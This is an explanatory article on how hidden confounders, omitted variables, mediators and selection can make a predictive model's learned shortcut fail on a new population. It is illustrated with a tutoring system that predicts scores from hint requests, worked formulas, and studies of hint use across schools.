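# Hidden confounders and omitted variables: why a predictive model's shortcut can fail on a new population

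## What are hidden confounders, learned shortcuts and new populations?

The measurements a predictive model uses usually leave out part of what drives the outcome. For example, tutoring software might predict a student's end-of-year test score from how often the student asks for a hint, with no record of what the student knew before the course. At the school that supplied the data, students who arrived knowing little asked for many hints and later scored badly, so the model learned to predict lower scores for students who ask for more hints. This may work well for next year's class at the same school. But at another school that installs the software, nearly all students arrive well prepared, and those who ask for hints mostly do so for other reasons, perhaps to check their work. The model still predicts low scores for them because it learned from students whose hint requests reflected how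 little they knew at the start.

Real systems have used hint data in much this way. *Using ITS Generated Data to Predict Standardized Test Scores* describes models for 117 middle-school students who used ASSISTments, an online tutor, in the 2010–2011 school year. A baseline that used only past results on the Massachusetts state test explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding the class average raised that to 50%. Models with features such as the percentage of hints, the number of attempts and the share of correct answers reached 57%. The share of correct answers reflects much of what a student knew, so those models were less exposed to this problem than a model that only counts hints. Counting hints is still reasonable, because hint use is typically a sign of a struggling student, as Karumbaiah, Ocumpaugh and Baker (2019) note in *The Influence of School Demographics on the Relationship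 Between Students' Help-Seeking Behavior*, though studies disagree about how it relates to learning.

The outcome is what the model predicts, here the test score. A feature is any measurement that goes into the model, here the hint count. Prediction means estimating a new case's outcome from its features. The training population is the group of people or cases the model learned from, and the target population is the group someone later uses it on. When data come from several identifiable sources, such as schools, hospitals or states, each source is called an environment.

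An omitted variable is a variable that affects the outcome but is missing from the model. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences both a feature and the outcome. For example, prior knowledge influences both how often students ask for hints and how they score on the exam. Many omitted variables are not confounders. Building work outside the exam hall may lower everyone's score, but it did not affect who asked for hints in October.

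A shortcut is a rule that predicts well on the training population and fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea in this form and illustrated it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy dropped to random guessing because it had learned position and ignored shape, which nothing in the training data marked as the intended rule.

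Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three in use: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the outcome is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. The choice of definition matters for the hint counter. If hints help students learn, the hint count has a causal link to the score, so the causal definition might not classify it as a shortcut, even though the weight the model gave it is badly wrong for the new school. Defining a shortcut as a feature that fails when the data shift would include it.

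### Where the hidden variable sits

Whether a predictive model still works on a new population depends on what the hidden variable influences. A causal graph shows these influences with arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value would change how likely B is, with everything else constant. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses three such graphs to work out what happens when a hidden variable becomes more or less common. If U is the hidden variable, X the features and Y the outcome, then P(X) is the distribution of the features. P(Y | X), which a predictive model tries to learn, is the distribution of the outcome among cases that share the same features.

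In the structure **U → X → Y**, the hidden variable U affects the features X directly and affects the outcome Y only through them. Suppose teachers at one school urge students to use hints, and this affects scores only through hint use. Two schools with different teachers will have different hint counts, but students with the same count will have the same distribution of scores. P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays fixed, which is called covariate shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then applied to older ones. The relationship it learned is still correct, though its training data may include few patients like the new ones.

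In **U → Y → X**, the hidden variable U affects the outcome Y directly, and the features X are consequences of the outcome, as symptoms are of a disease. P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays fixed. This is called label shift, because "label" is the machine-learning word for the recorded outcome. In Butler and colleagues' hospital version, disease rates differ between sites, but the disease looks the same everywhere. The old predictions go wrong in a way that is easy to describe. If a symptom appears in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, a patient with the symptom has an 89% chance of having the disease where half the patients are sick, but only a 30% chance where one in twenty is sick. Someone who knows the new disease rate can correct for it.

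The features can instead cause the outcome, with the hidden variable still affecting only the outcome (X → Y ← U). Stricter marking at one school is an example. Students ask for hints exactly as before, so P(X) doesn't change, but the same hint count now goes with a lower score. A change in P(Y | X) is called concept shift, and this is its pure form because P(X) stays the same. The marking standard is an omitted variable that can make the predictions less accurate even though it isn't a confounder.

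**U → X and U → Y**, with or without a further arrow from X to Y. Now the hidden variable is a confounder, and a change in its distribution is a confounding shift. The reason it does so much damage is visible in one line of probability:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U) × P(U | X), summed over the values of U.

The typical result for students with a given hint count is an average over well and poorly prepared students, weighted by their shares among students with that count. If a new school has a different mix of students, this average changes even if every kind of student behaves exactly as before. This cannot happen under U → X → Y, because the hidden variable gives no further information about the result once the features are known.

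Reddy and colleagues point out that under a pure confounding shift, the joint distribution of features and outcome *given U* is the same in every environment. The model cannot use this regularity directly because nobody recorded U.

### Two schools and a reversal

Invented figures make it concrete. Each school below has 1,000 students, and preparation is the variable the software never sees.

| Students | Passed, many hints | Passed, few hints |
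|---|---|---|
| School A, well prepared (500) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| School A, poorly prepared (500) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| School A, everyone | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| School B, well prepared (950) | 171 of 190 (90%) | 608 of 760 (80%) |
| School B, poorly prepared (50) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| School B, everyone | 187 of 230 (81%) | 611 of 770 (79%) |

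Among both well-prepared and poorly prepared students at School A, those who take many hints pass more often than their classmates, by ten percentage points. When the two groups are combined, heavy hint users pass less often, by twenty points. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. It happens here because four in five of the heavy hint users are poorly prepared, so their combined pass rate mostly reflects poor preparation.

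A model trained on data from School A therefore predicts a lower chance of passing for students who use many hints. At School B, only about one in six heavy hint users is poorly prepared, and heavy users are very slightly more likely to pass than other students. The model gives these heavy users a 50% chance of passing, but 81% of them pass.

Almost everything the software can observe differs between the two schools. The share of students who take many hints falls from 50% to 23%, and the overall pass rate rises from 60% to 80%. Among students who pass, the share who took many hints drops from 42% to 23%. The pass rate at a given hint count also changes. So P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) all shift. Strictly defined, covariate shift and concept shift exclude each other, because the first requires P(Y | X) to stay fixed and the second requires it to change, even though P(X) and P(Y | X)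 both change here. But the pass rate within each preparation group is the same at both schools. The students' habits are the same too, with a fifth of the well prepared and four fifths of the poorly prepared taking many hints.

Pooling data from different environments can also cause the reversal. Reddy and colleagues simulated several environments that differed in the average level of the hidden variable. The outcome rose with the feature within each environment, but a straight line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards.

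*Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* considers a model built on patients from before a new treatment arrived and applied to patients who came after. It gives sufficient conditions for the model's predictions of untreated risk to carry over, even if some variables are unmeasured. Any variable that influences the outcome must either be in the model and correctly handled, or have the same distribution in both populations among people with the same features. The relationship between features and outcome must also stay the same. The schools don't meet the distribution condition, since 80% of heavy hint users are poorly prepared at School A and 17% at School B.

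All this reasoning assumes a known graph, which practitioners rarely have. They can see that predictions have gone wrong, but not necessarily why. Butler and colleagues stress that a changed P(Y | X) may come from a changed mechanism, a shifted confounder or a biased selection of cases, and that each needs a different remedy. In their fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a new hospital. The investigators reweight the training patients to resemble the new ones, which is the usual remedy for covariate shift, but this barely helps. The problem is that the hospital has different monitors, and calibrating the measurements fixes it.

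### Predicting an outcome and estimating a cause

Whether the School A model is wrong about School A depends on what it is used for. A teacher trying to find students who are likely to fail should look at the heavy hint users, because half of them will. But a teacher deciding whether to switch the hints off should ignore the pooled figures, because equally prepared students did better with more hints. Even that comparison would settle the matter only if preparation were the sole confounder.

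*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal explanations, from predictive modelling, which applies a model to data to predict new observations. The features in a predictive model need not cause the outcome. Allison (2014), in *Prediction vs. Causation in Regression Analysis*, explains that a missing confounder can invalidate a causal analysis because it biases the estimated effect. Allison considers this much less of a problem for prediction, where the aim is the best forecast from the available variables and there are no "true" weights to estimate.

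Shmueli shows that a model with the wrong causal structure can sometimes predict better than the correct one. Expected squared prediction error is the sum of the irreducible noise in the outcome, the squared bias from a misspecified model, and the variance from estimating the model on a limited sample. Dropping a weak but real cause adds a little squared bias but may reduce the variance by more. This calculation depends on the assumption that new cases follow the same relationship as the old ones, which is false under a confounding shift.

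Researchers often confuse prediction with causal explanation. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) reviewed 180 observational studies from medical journals in *Prediction or causality?* and found that 46 of them (26%) mixed up the two aims. In 14 of the 47 prediction studies, researchers interpreted predictors as causes. The review illustrates the danger with a model in which taking medication predicts death. The prediction may be sound because sicker people take more medicine, but it doesn't mean that patients should stop taking it.

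Ramspek and colleagues also fault five prediction studies for listing residual confounding as a limitation, because they consider confounding an inappropriate concept in pure prediction. That criticism is fair when a model is used only on patients like those it was trained on, but too hasty when it will be used on a new population. The hint counter is purely predictive, and it still fails at School B because of a confounder.

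An image experiment in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) shows how a shortcut can help a model on data like its training data and hurt it on a new population. The researchers took 4,800 pictures of cats and as many of dogs, and put a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They measured AUROC, roughly the chance that a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture; guessing gives 0.5. On new pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, models trained on the marked pictures scored 0.92, against 0.90 for models trained and tested without watermarks. The watermark was useful information as long as the pattern held. When half of each species carried the mark, the same models scored 0.79, while models trained on such balanced pictures scored about 0.89. Strictly, the experiment had no confounder, since the researchers assigned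 the watermark by species. In a real photo archive, the confounder might be a photographer who marks every picture and mostly photographs dogs.

### Where the ideas come from

The statistical problem is older than machine learning. John Stuart Mill wrote about confounding in 1843, Karl Pearson and Udny Yule described the reversals now called Simpson's paradox around 1900, and Edward Simpson published his paper in 1951. Confounding became a central concern in epidemiology because researchers often cannot randomly assign people to smoke or take a drug. Econometricians call the same problem omitted-variable bias, the part of a feature's estimated weight that is due to a missing variable correlated with it. Both fields mostly wanted to identify causes, and treated the missing variable as a source of bias in their estimates.

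Machine-learning researchers came to the problem by watching accurate models fail on new data. They had several names for it, including dataset bias, learning under covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped these under the name shortcut learning. In 2025, Reddy and colleagues linked the failures to hidden confounders, arguing that shifts between environments usually result from a change in an unmeasured variable.

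## How can leaving out one variable reverse what a feature means?

The reversal between School A and School B follows from a short formula that econometricians use to study omitted-variable bias. Suppose a student's score Y depends on hint requests H and prior knowledge K as follows:

Y = bH + cK

Here b is the number of points one more hint adds when prior knowledge stays the same, and c is the number of points one more unit of prior knowledge adds when the hint count stays the same. The software records H and Y but not K, so it can only fit a line that predicts Y from H. The line with the smallest average squared error has a slope of Cov(H,Y) / Var(H). Variance (Var) is a quantity's average squared distance from its mean. Covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Replacing Y with bH + cK gives

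Cov(H,Y) = b·Var(H) + c·Cov(H,K)

and dividing by Var(H) gives the omitted-variable formula:

fitted slope on H = b + c·Cov(H,K) / Var(H)

The fraction at the end is the slope from predicting K from H. It measures how much prior knowledge differs, on average, between students whose hint counts differ by one. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) compares a "long" regression that includes the missing variable with a "short" one that leaves it out. Their coefficients differ by this product of two slopes. If the model has other features, only the part of K that those features don't account for contributes to the bias.

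According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), the sign of the bias is the product of the signs of the two slopes. Prior knowledge raises scores and goes with fewer hints, so leaving it out pushes the slope on hints downwards. The slope changes sign only if the bias has the opposite sign to b and is larger in magnitude. If K has no effect on scores, or no correlation with H, the bias is zero. For example, building work outside the exam hall lowers everyone's score but is unrelated to how many hints each student used, so leaving it out doesn't distort the weight on hints.

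The formula reproduces the figures for the two schools exactly. With yes-or-no variables, the fraction is the share of heavy hint users who are well prepared minus the share of other students who are. At School A, these shares are 20% and 80%, a difference of −0.6. Heavy hint use adds 10 percentage points to the pass rate and good preparation adds 50, so the fitted slope is 0.10 + 0.50 × (−0.6) = −0.20, which is the 20-point deficit in the combined data. At School B, the shares are 83% and 99%, and the same calculation gives +0.02.

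*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) gives an example from a comparison of kidney-stone treatments that Charig and colleagues published in 1986. Open surgery cleared 93.1% of small stones, against 86.7% for a less invasive procedure, and 73.0% of large stones, against 68.8%. For all stones together, however, open surgery did worse, at 78.0% against 82.6%. Doctors had tended to use the less invasive procedure on small stones, which are easier to treat. About 75% of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the other patients. A large stone lowered the success rate by roughly 19 points, so this 52-point imbalance biased the overall comparison by about 10 points against open surgery, turning an advantage of about five points into a deficit of about five.

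### A reversal caused only by the spread of prior knowledge

The slope can flip even if a school's students are no better prepared on average. In this example, prior knowledge K has a mean of 0 and a variance of v. Hint requests, measured from the average, follow H = −K + e, where e is every other reason to ask for a hint, has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to K. The score is Y = H + 4K, so each hint adds one point and each unit of prior knowledge adds four.

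In this set-up Var(H) = v + 1 and Cov(H,K) = −v, so

fitted slope = 1 − 4v/(v + 1) = (1 − 3v)/(1 + v)

The slope is −1 at a school where v = 1 and +1/3 at a school where v = 0.2, with the sign changing at v = 1/3. The schools differ only in v, the spread of prior knowledge. Hints help equally at both, students with the same prior knowledge ask for them in the same way, and average prior knowledge is the same.

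The slope changes sign because a hint request is also evidence about what the student knew beforehand. At v = 1, half the variation in requests comes from prior knowledge, and one extra request lowers the best estimate of K by half a unit. That lowers the predicted score by two points, which is more than the one point the hint adds. At v = 0.2, only a sixth of the variation comes from prior knowledge, so an extra request lowers the estimate by a sixth of a unit. That is worth two thirds of a point, which is less than the hint adds.

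The model trained at v = 1 predicts a score of −H, which is worse than predicting the mean at the other school, where v = 0.2. Substituting for H gives Y = 3K + e, so scores have a variance of 9v + 1, which is also the mean squared error of predicting the mean for everyone. The model's error is Y + H = 2K + 2e, which has a mean square of 4v + 4. At the training school, the model's mean squared error is 8 and the variance is 10, so the model removes a fifth of the error from predicting the mean. At the other school, its mean squared error is 4.8 and the variance is 2.8, so the school would do better to ignore the hints and predict the mean.

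Refitting the line at v = 0.2 would give an error of 2.67, barely below the variance. Hint counts therefore contain little useful information at that school, and nearly all the harm comes from keeping the old weight. The model becomes worse than predicting the mean once v drops below 0.6, even though the best slope at that point is still negative (−0.5), half as steep as the model's.

Replacing the learned weight with the true effect of a hint, +1, would not fix the prediction. The error would be 16v, which is 16 at the first school and 3.2 at the second. At both schools, that is worse than predicting the mean. The model lacks information about prior knowledge, which a pretest could partly supply.

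### Why more data from the same population does not help

The same dependence appears when the relationships are nonlinear, because P(Y | X) is still an average of P(Y | X, U) over the values of the hidden variable U, weighted by P(U | X). By Bayes' rule, P(U | X) is proportional to P(X | U) × P(U), so what the model learns depends on P(U), the hidden variable's distribution in the population. This is why heavy hint users are mostly poorly prepared at School A and mostly well prepared at School B, although the students' habits are the same.

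*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) uses this weighted average to show that the best predictor for a new population depends on how the confounder is distributed in that population. The paper also assumes that every kind of case in the new population occurred somewhere in the training data. Without that assumption, the average could include a term that the model had no data to learn.

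More students from the training school only make the estimate of −1 more precise. In the worked example, the slope's standard error is about 0.2 with 100 students and 0.02 with 10,000. Neither sample brings the estimate closer to +1/3, because −1 is the correct slope for that school. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, argue more generally that minimising error under hidden confounding yields unstable correlations, even with data on the whole population. In their example, a feature with a true effect of +1 gets a fitted weight of −1.02, but this weight can't be reproduced from the printed equations, which would make the outcome constant.

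The training data cannot show that there is a problem. Suppose another school has no confounder, each hint actually lowers a student's score by one point, and the rest of the score is noise with a variance of 8. If all the quantities follow bell curves, hint counts and scores at that school have the same joint distribution as in the worked example at v = 1. No analysis of H and Y alone could distinguish the two schools, although the slope would stay at −1 after a change in prior knowledge only at the school without the confounder.

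Data from more schools help only if v differs between the schools. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when a shortcut has the same correlation with the outcome in every training environment, nothing in the data shows that it is unstable. For example, twenty schools with v = 1 would all give a slope of −1.

Reweighting the training students to match the new school's hint counts doesn't help either. In the bell-curve version of the example, the average score at each hint count lies exactly on the line −H, so any such reweighting gives the same line. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), which concerns systems trained to copy an expert's actions, attributes this failure to bias in the learned conditional distribution, which doesn't change when some inputs become more or less common.

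### Three ways the link can change

A hidden confounder has a distribution, an effect on the feature and an effect on the outcome, and any of these can differ in a new population. To separate them, let a be the strength with which prior knowledge reduces hint use, so that H = −aK + e. The best slope is then

b − c·a·v/(a²v + 1)

Each row below changes one number from the training school, where v = 1, a = 1 and c = 4. Hints add one point in every row.

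| Change at the new school | Best slope | Old model's error | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 8 | 10 |
| Prior knowledge varies less (v = 0.2) | +0.33 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Prior knowledge affects hint use less (a = 0.2) | +0.23 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| Prior knowledge affects scores less (c = 1) | +0.50 | 5 | 1 |

The change in a might come from software that locks hints until a student has made several attempts, so that well-prepared and poorly prepared students use them at more similar rates. The change in c might come from an exam that covers only material taught in the course. Either change flips the slope and makes the old model worse than predicting the mean. The slope can also flip without any change in the confounder. If students at the new school have many more unrelated reasons to ask for hints, which raises the variance of e from 1 to 5, the best slope is again +1/3.

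Only the change in v is a confounding shift in the sense used here, but some researchers use the term more broadly. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data pooled from several sources, treats a record's source as a confounder because it affects both the features and how common the outcome is. It defines provenance shift as a change in the correlation between source and outcome, and classes this as a kind of confounding shift. Neither the mix of sources nor the overall frequency of the outcome has to change. Suppose two clinics each supply half the records, and 60% of patients at the first have a disease, compared with 20% at the second. If those rates swap, 40% of all patients still have the disease, but any phrase typical of the first clinic's notes is now associated with a lower chance of disease instead of a higher one.

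Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts severe dementia within two years partly from whether a patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. Some sites prescribe it cautiously, while others prescribe it early as a preventive measure, so the same prescription implies a different state of health depending on the site.

Real populations often differ in several of these ways at once, and some test problems imitate this. In the confounded-shift test in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), the confounder's relationships with both the feature and the outcome vary across environments. Prashant and colleagues' method estimates the confounder's new distribution and adjusts the predictions to match, which assumes that the confounder's effects on the feature and outcome are unchanged. A school with a different exam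 would violate that assumption, and even a perfect estimate of its students' prior knowledge would not be enough to determine how much that knowledge now affects the outcome.

### When only the average changes

A change in the confounder's mean is the mildest confounding shift in a linear model. If average prior knowledge rises by m while its variance stays at 1, the variances and covariances don't change, so the slope stays at −1 and the best line becomes Y = 2m − H. With m = 1, every prediction from the old model is two points below the new best line, and the model's mean squared error rises from 8 to 12. The old model still ranks students as well as hint counts allow, and adding two points to each prediction removes the added error. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) applies the omitted-variable formula to intercepts as well as slopes, and shows that differences in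 both between two populations depend on which variables the regression omits.

This reassuring result depends on keeping the populations separate. Two equally large schools might each have v = 0.2, with average prior knowledge 0.9 units above the overall mean in one school and 0.9 units below it in the other. The slope within each school is +1/3. Pooling the data raises the variance of prior knowledge to 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01 and changes the fitted slope to about −1. The reversal in the pooled simulation by Reddy and colleagues arose in the same way.

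The result also depends on the linear form, because a change in the confounder's mean can alter the slope if hints help poorly prepared students more than others. For a yes-or-no confounder that is true of a share p of students, the variance is p(1 − p), so a change in the mean nearly always changes the variance too. When the well-prepared share rose from 50% at School A to 95% at School B, the mean rose and the variance fell.

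A curved relationship can also reverse what a feature means, even without a confounder. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* notes that a missing squared term acts as an omitted variable. If a few hints help students but many harm them, a straight line fitted to the data will slope upwards at a school where students ask for few hints and downwards at one where they ask for many. Fitting a curve instead fixes this without any new measurement.

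### When the missing variable comes after the feature

A mediator is a variable through which a feature affects the outcome. Suppose hints reduce the practice students do on their own. Each hint still adds one point directly, but it also removes half a unit of practice, and each unit of practice adds four points. If the model omits practice, the fitted slope on hints is 1 + 4 × (−0.5) = −1, the same as in the example with prior knowledge at v = 1.

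With suitable variances, the two cases are statistically indistinguishable, even to someone who records all three variables. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) states the general result that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be separated only on conceptual grounds. Here the order of events separates them, because students had their prior knowledge before they asked for hints, and the loss of practice came afterwards.

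Switching off the hints would lower scores if prior knowledge explains the negative slope, but raise them if lost practice explains it. In that second case, the slope correctly describes the full effect of a hint. A teacher who wants to know that full effect should adjust for prior knowledge but not for practice. Glymour makes the same point about exercise, which prevents heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol. A study that controls for cholesterol will make exercise look less effective than it is.

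Prediction is also more stable when the missing variable is a mediator. Students at a new school may vary more or less in how many hints they request, but the slope stays at −1 as long as each hint displaces the same amount of practice and practice has the same effect. But at a school where teachers fix the hours of practice, hints can't displace any, and the slope becomes +1. Recording practice would let the model handle both schools, provided the record is available when the model makes its forecast. A forecast in the first week of term can use a pretest but not later practice.

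### When some people never enter the data

Selection can reverse a slope even if the feature and the hidden variable are unrelated in the whole population. Take 1,000 students, half of them well prepared, and let half of each group use many hints. With the pass rates from the earlier table, 65% of heavy hint users pass, against 55% of the others. Now suppose the software's data come only from an honours course, which admits every well-prepared student but admits poorly prepared students only if they used many hints. Heavy hint users in the course still pass at a rate of 65%, but the other students are now all well prepared, and 80% of them pass. Excluding the 250 poorly prepared students who used fewer hints has turned heavy hint users' ten-point advantage into a fifteen-point deficit.

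Admission to the course is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Restricting the data to one value of a collider creates a correlation between its causes. McMilin (2022) explains in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* that a model trained on such data learns P(Y | X, S), where S stands for being selected. McMilin also advises adjusting for a common cause but not for a common effect.

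In the honours course, measuring preparation would still correct the prediction, because admission depended only on preparation and hint use. This stops working when the outcome influences who enters the data. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a simplified version of early testing in Britain, in which only health workers and people ill enough for hospital received tests. The data therefore included mild cases among health workers but not among other people. This made working in health care look protective, even if greater exposure to the virus made health workers sicker on average. Asking the tested people more questions could not fix this, because the untested mild cases would still be missing.

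Griffith and colleagues also discuss a symptom-tracking app whose users reported whether they took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug. Those who did were twice as likely to report Covid-19 based on their symptoms. Among users who had been tested, the association reversed and the drugs appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the two groups were selected differently.

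Selection harms prediction only when the target population is selected differently. Griffith and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts who will test positive among people tested in London. It should work in the North East of England if the same factors determine who gets a test there, but it will do worse at predicting infection in the general population.

Selection based on unrecorded information can also make an algorithm favour the group that decision-makers treat worse. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, study algorithms trained on police searches, where the data record whether someone carried contraband only if an officer searched them. Suppose half the people in each of two groups behave nervously, and 30% of the nervous people and 10% of the calm ones carry contraband. Officers search only nervous people in one group but, out of prejudice, search everyone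 in the other. The recorded rate is 30% for the first group and 20% for the second, although the true rate is 20% in both. An algorithm without data on nervousness will therefore rate the group that faced prejudice as less risky. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It disappears if the algorithm is instead trained to predict whom officers search, but the algorithm then reproduces their prejudice.

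McMilin's simulations suggest that selection damages a prediction most when the feature contains no real cause of the outcome. The simulations kept about 5% of cases, chosen by the sum of two unrelated variables and some noise, which made the two variables correlated. This selection strongly distorted the link between feature and outcome when the feature contained no real cause, but hardly changed it when the feature contained one.

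The best protection is to decide who enters the data before collecting it, as Griffith and colleagues recommend. If the data already exist, researchers can look for information about the people left out. *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias* does this for a group of hospitalised Covid-19 patients, when only about 15% of cases were severe enough to need hospital care.

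## Does asking for hints mean a student is doing badly?

The worked examples so far assumed that students who know less ask for more hints. Many do, but two students with the same gaps in their knowledge can differ in whether they decide to ask. A student first has to notice being stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) treats an explicit request for help as evidence that the student has noticed, which a wrong answer doesn't provide. A high hint count can therefore come from good study habits as well as from weak mathematics.

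A request for a hint can also come from wanting the answer without working it out. In ASSISTments, students can't move on until they enter the correct answer, and the last hint, called the bottom-out hint, gives them the answer. Gurung (2021), in *Examining Student Effort on Hint through Response Time Decomposition*, points out that the software logs students' actions but not their thinking. A student who considers two hints and then solves the problem leaves the same log as one who clicks through two hints to copy the answer: a start, two requests and a correct answer. Gurung tries to tell these students apart by the time between actions, on the theory that students who read a hint wait longer before their next click. But a long pause could also mean that the student is chatting.

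*HelpCoach* (2026), a paper on help from AI tutors, argues that the scope and form of the help a student requests matter more than how often the student asks. Pride also affects whether students ask for help. In an earlier study that Karumbaiah and colleagues describe, students used help more when designers relabelled it as a chance to "work together" with the software.

Students ask for hints for many possible reasons, so it is not surprising that studies of hint use disagree. Karumbaiah and colleagues list some studies that link hint use to less learning, some that link it to more, and some that find a benefit only after accounting for the time students spend on each hint. *Apriori-based Analysis of Learned Helplessness in Mathematics Tutoring* (2026) highlights different patterns in two groups of students. In one group, hint use and mistakes occurred together 1.77 times as often as they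 would if they were unrelated. In the other, which came from different schools, the highlighted patterns involve skipped problems instead.

Offering hints can help students even if heavy hint users do worse overall, as at School A. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis comparing tutoring software with regular classrooms, found a statistically significant benefit for on-demand hints.

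### Hints and accuracy in 110 Texas schools

Karumbaiah and colleagues (2019) provide the most direct evidence that asking for a hint means different things at different schools. They analyzed a year of logs (2017–18) from 9,122 students in grades two to five at 110 Texas schools. The students used Reasoning Mind Foundations, a mathematics tutor that shows hints only on request. The researchers counted how many hints each student requested over the year (27 on average) and measured each student's accuracy on the basic problems of the core curriculum.

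Across all students, hints and accuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.008), but within individual schools the correlation ranged from −0.39 to 0.40. A model trained on the pooled data would give hints almost no weight, even if asking for them was a warning sign at some schools and a good sign at others.

The researchers then checked whether each school's correlation was related to the school's characteristics. In the table below, a positive number means that schools with more of a characteristic tended to have a more positive correlation between hints and accuracy. The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed.

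| School characteristic | Correlation with the hint–accuracy link | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share with limited English proficiency | 0.31 | 0.001 |
| Urban location | 0.29 | 0.002 |
| Share economically disadvantaged | 0.26 | 0.007 |
| Share White | −0.19 | 0.042 |
| Share Hispanic | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Share African American | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Share Asian | −0.04 | 0.70 |
| Share in special education | −0.002 | 0.98 |

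So heavy hint use was a better sign at urban schools and at schools with more poverty and more students still learning English.

### How much of the spread is chance?

Chance probably accounts for some of the range from −0.39 to 0.40, because some schools had as few as 25 students. Even if hints and accuracy were unrelated at every school, a correlation calculated from n students would typically differ from zero by about 1/√(n − 1). That is 0.20 for 25 students and 0.12 for 75, the average school size in the study.

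School sizes had a standard deviation of 70, so there were many small schools and a few large ones. Given that spread, the average size, and the minimum size of 25, chance alone would produce school correlations with a standard deviation between 0.12 and 0.17. A plausible skewed distribution of sizes gives about 0.15. Karumbaiah and colleagues observed a standard deviation of 0.18.

The variances of real differences and chance errors add, so the real differences between schools have a standard deviation of roughly √(0.18² − 0.15²), or about 0.10. On that estimate, nearly all schools have a true correlation between −0.2 and 0.2. Chance alone could explain the most extreme results. If all 110 schools had a true correlation of zero and chance errors of 0.15, we would expect the lowest and highest results to be around −0.38 and 0.38.

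The demographic associations are better evidence, because sampling noise should not correlate with poverty or language. Noise also weakens measured associations, so the true ones may be stronger than those in the table. With eight characteristics tested, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.006. Limited English and urban location meet that threshold, and poverty narrowly misses it.

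One large urban district supplied 62 of the 110 schools, and only about 66 of the schools were urban. Comparing urban schools with the rest is therefore close to comparing that district with all the others. If that district also has more poverty and more English learners, the three strongest associations may all reflect something about how it teaches mathematics or uses the software. The p-values are also too low because they were calculated as if the 110 schools were independent.

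Karumbaiah and colleagues also surveyed students about their confidence in mathematics, and here the evidence is thinner. Only 2,238 students at 22 schools completed the surveys, about 100 per school, so chance alone should produce a standard deviation of at least 0.10. At the start of the year, the correlations between hints and confidence had a standard deviation of 0.084, which is less than that. The link was more negative at schools with more English learners and more positive at schools with more students in special education. (The paper's discussion gives the opposite sign for special education, but its table and results section agree on the positive one.)

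None of this shows that prior knowledge is the cause. The study had no pretest, so there was no way to check whether students with equal knowledge behaved alike at different schools. Its hint counts were raw totals, and students who attempt more problems have more chances to ask. The software includes optional harder problems, but the accuracy measure covers only the basic ones. If strong students at a school go on to the optional problems and ask for hints on them, hint counts there would rise with accuracy even if every student asked only when stuck.

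### Separating the hint from the student

To find out what a hint does, researchers need to compare cases that differ in hint use but not in knowledge. One approach is to compare students with themselves. Roll and colleagues' within-student analysis, as Karumbaiah and colleagues summarise it, found that help benefited students only when they had a medium level of skill. This approach controls for stable traits such as general ability or a dislike of asking, but not for the gaps in knowledge that make the same student ask on one step and not on another.

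Another approach is to examine more closely what counts as failure. Goldin, Koedinger and Aleven (2013), in *Hints*, started from earlier models in which hints appeared to reduce performance. They found this implausible because a hint may confuse a student but doesn't remove knowledge. Their data came from 51 ninth-grade students working on 170 geometry problems, divided into 1,666 steps.

Students asked for a hint on only 5% of first tries at a step. After that request, their next action was another hint request 70% of the time, a wrong answer 5% of the time and, by subtraction, a right answer 25% of the time. After a wrong first answer, those figures were 22%, 35% and 43%. A model that scores each action as correct or not correct will make hints look harmful, because a right answer follows a hint less often than it follows an error. But when students did try to answer, they were right 83%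 of the time after a hint and 55% of the time after an error. These percentages cover only the second action on a step. For answers after hints in general, the paper puts the success rate at about half.

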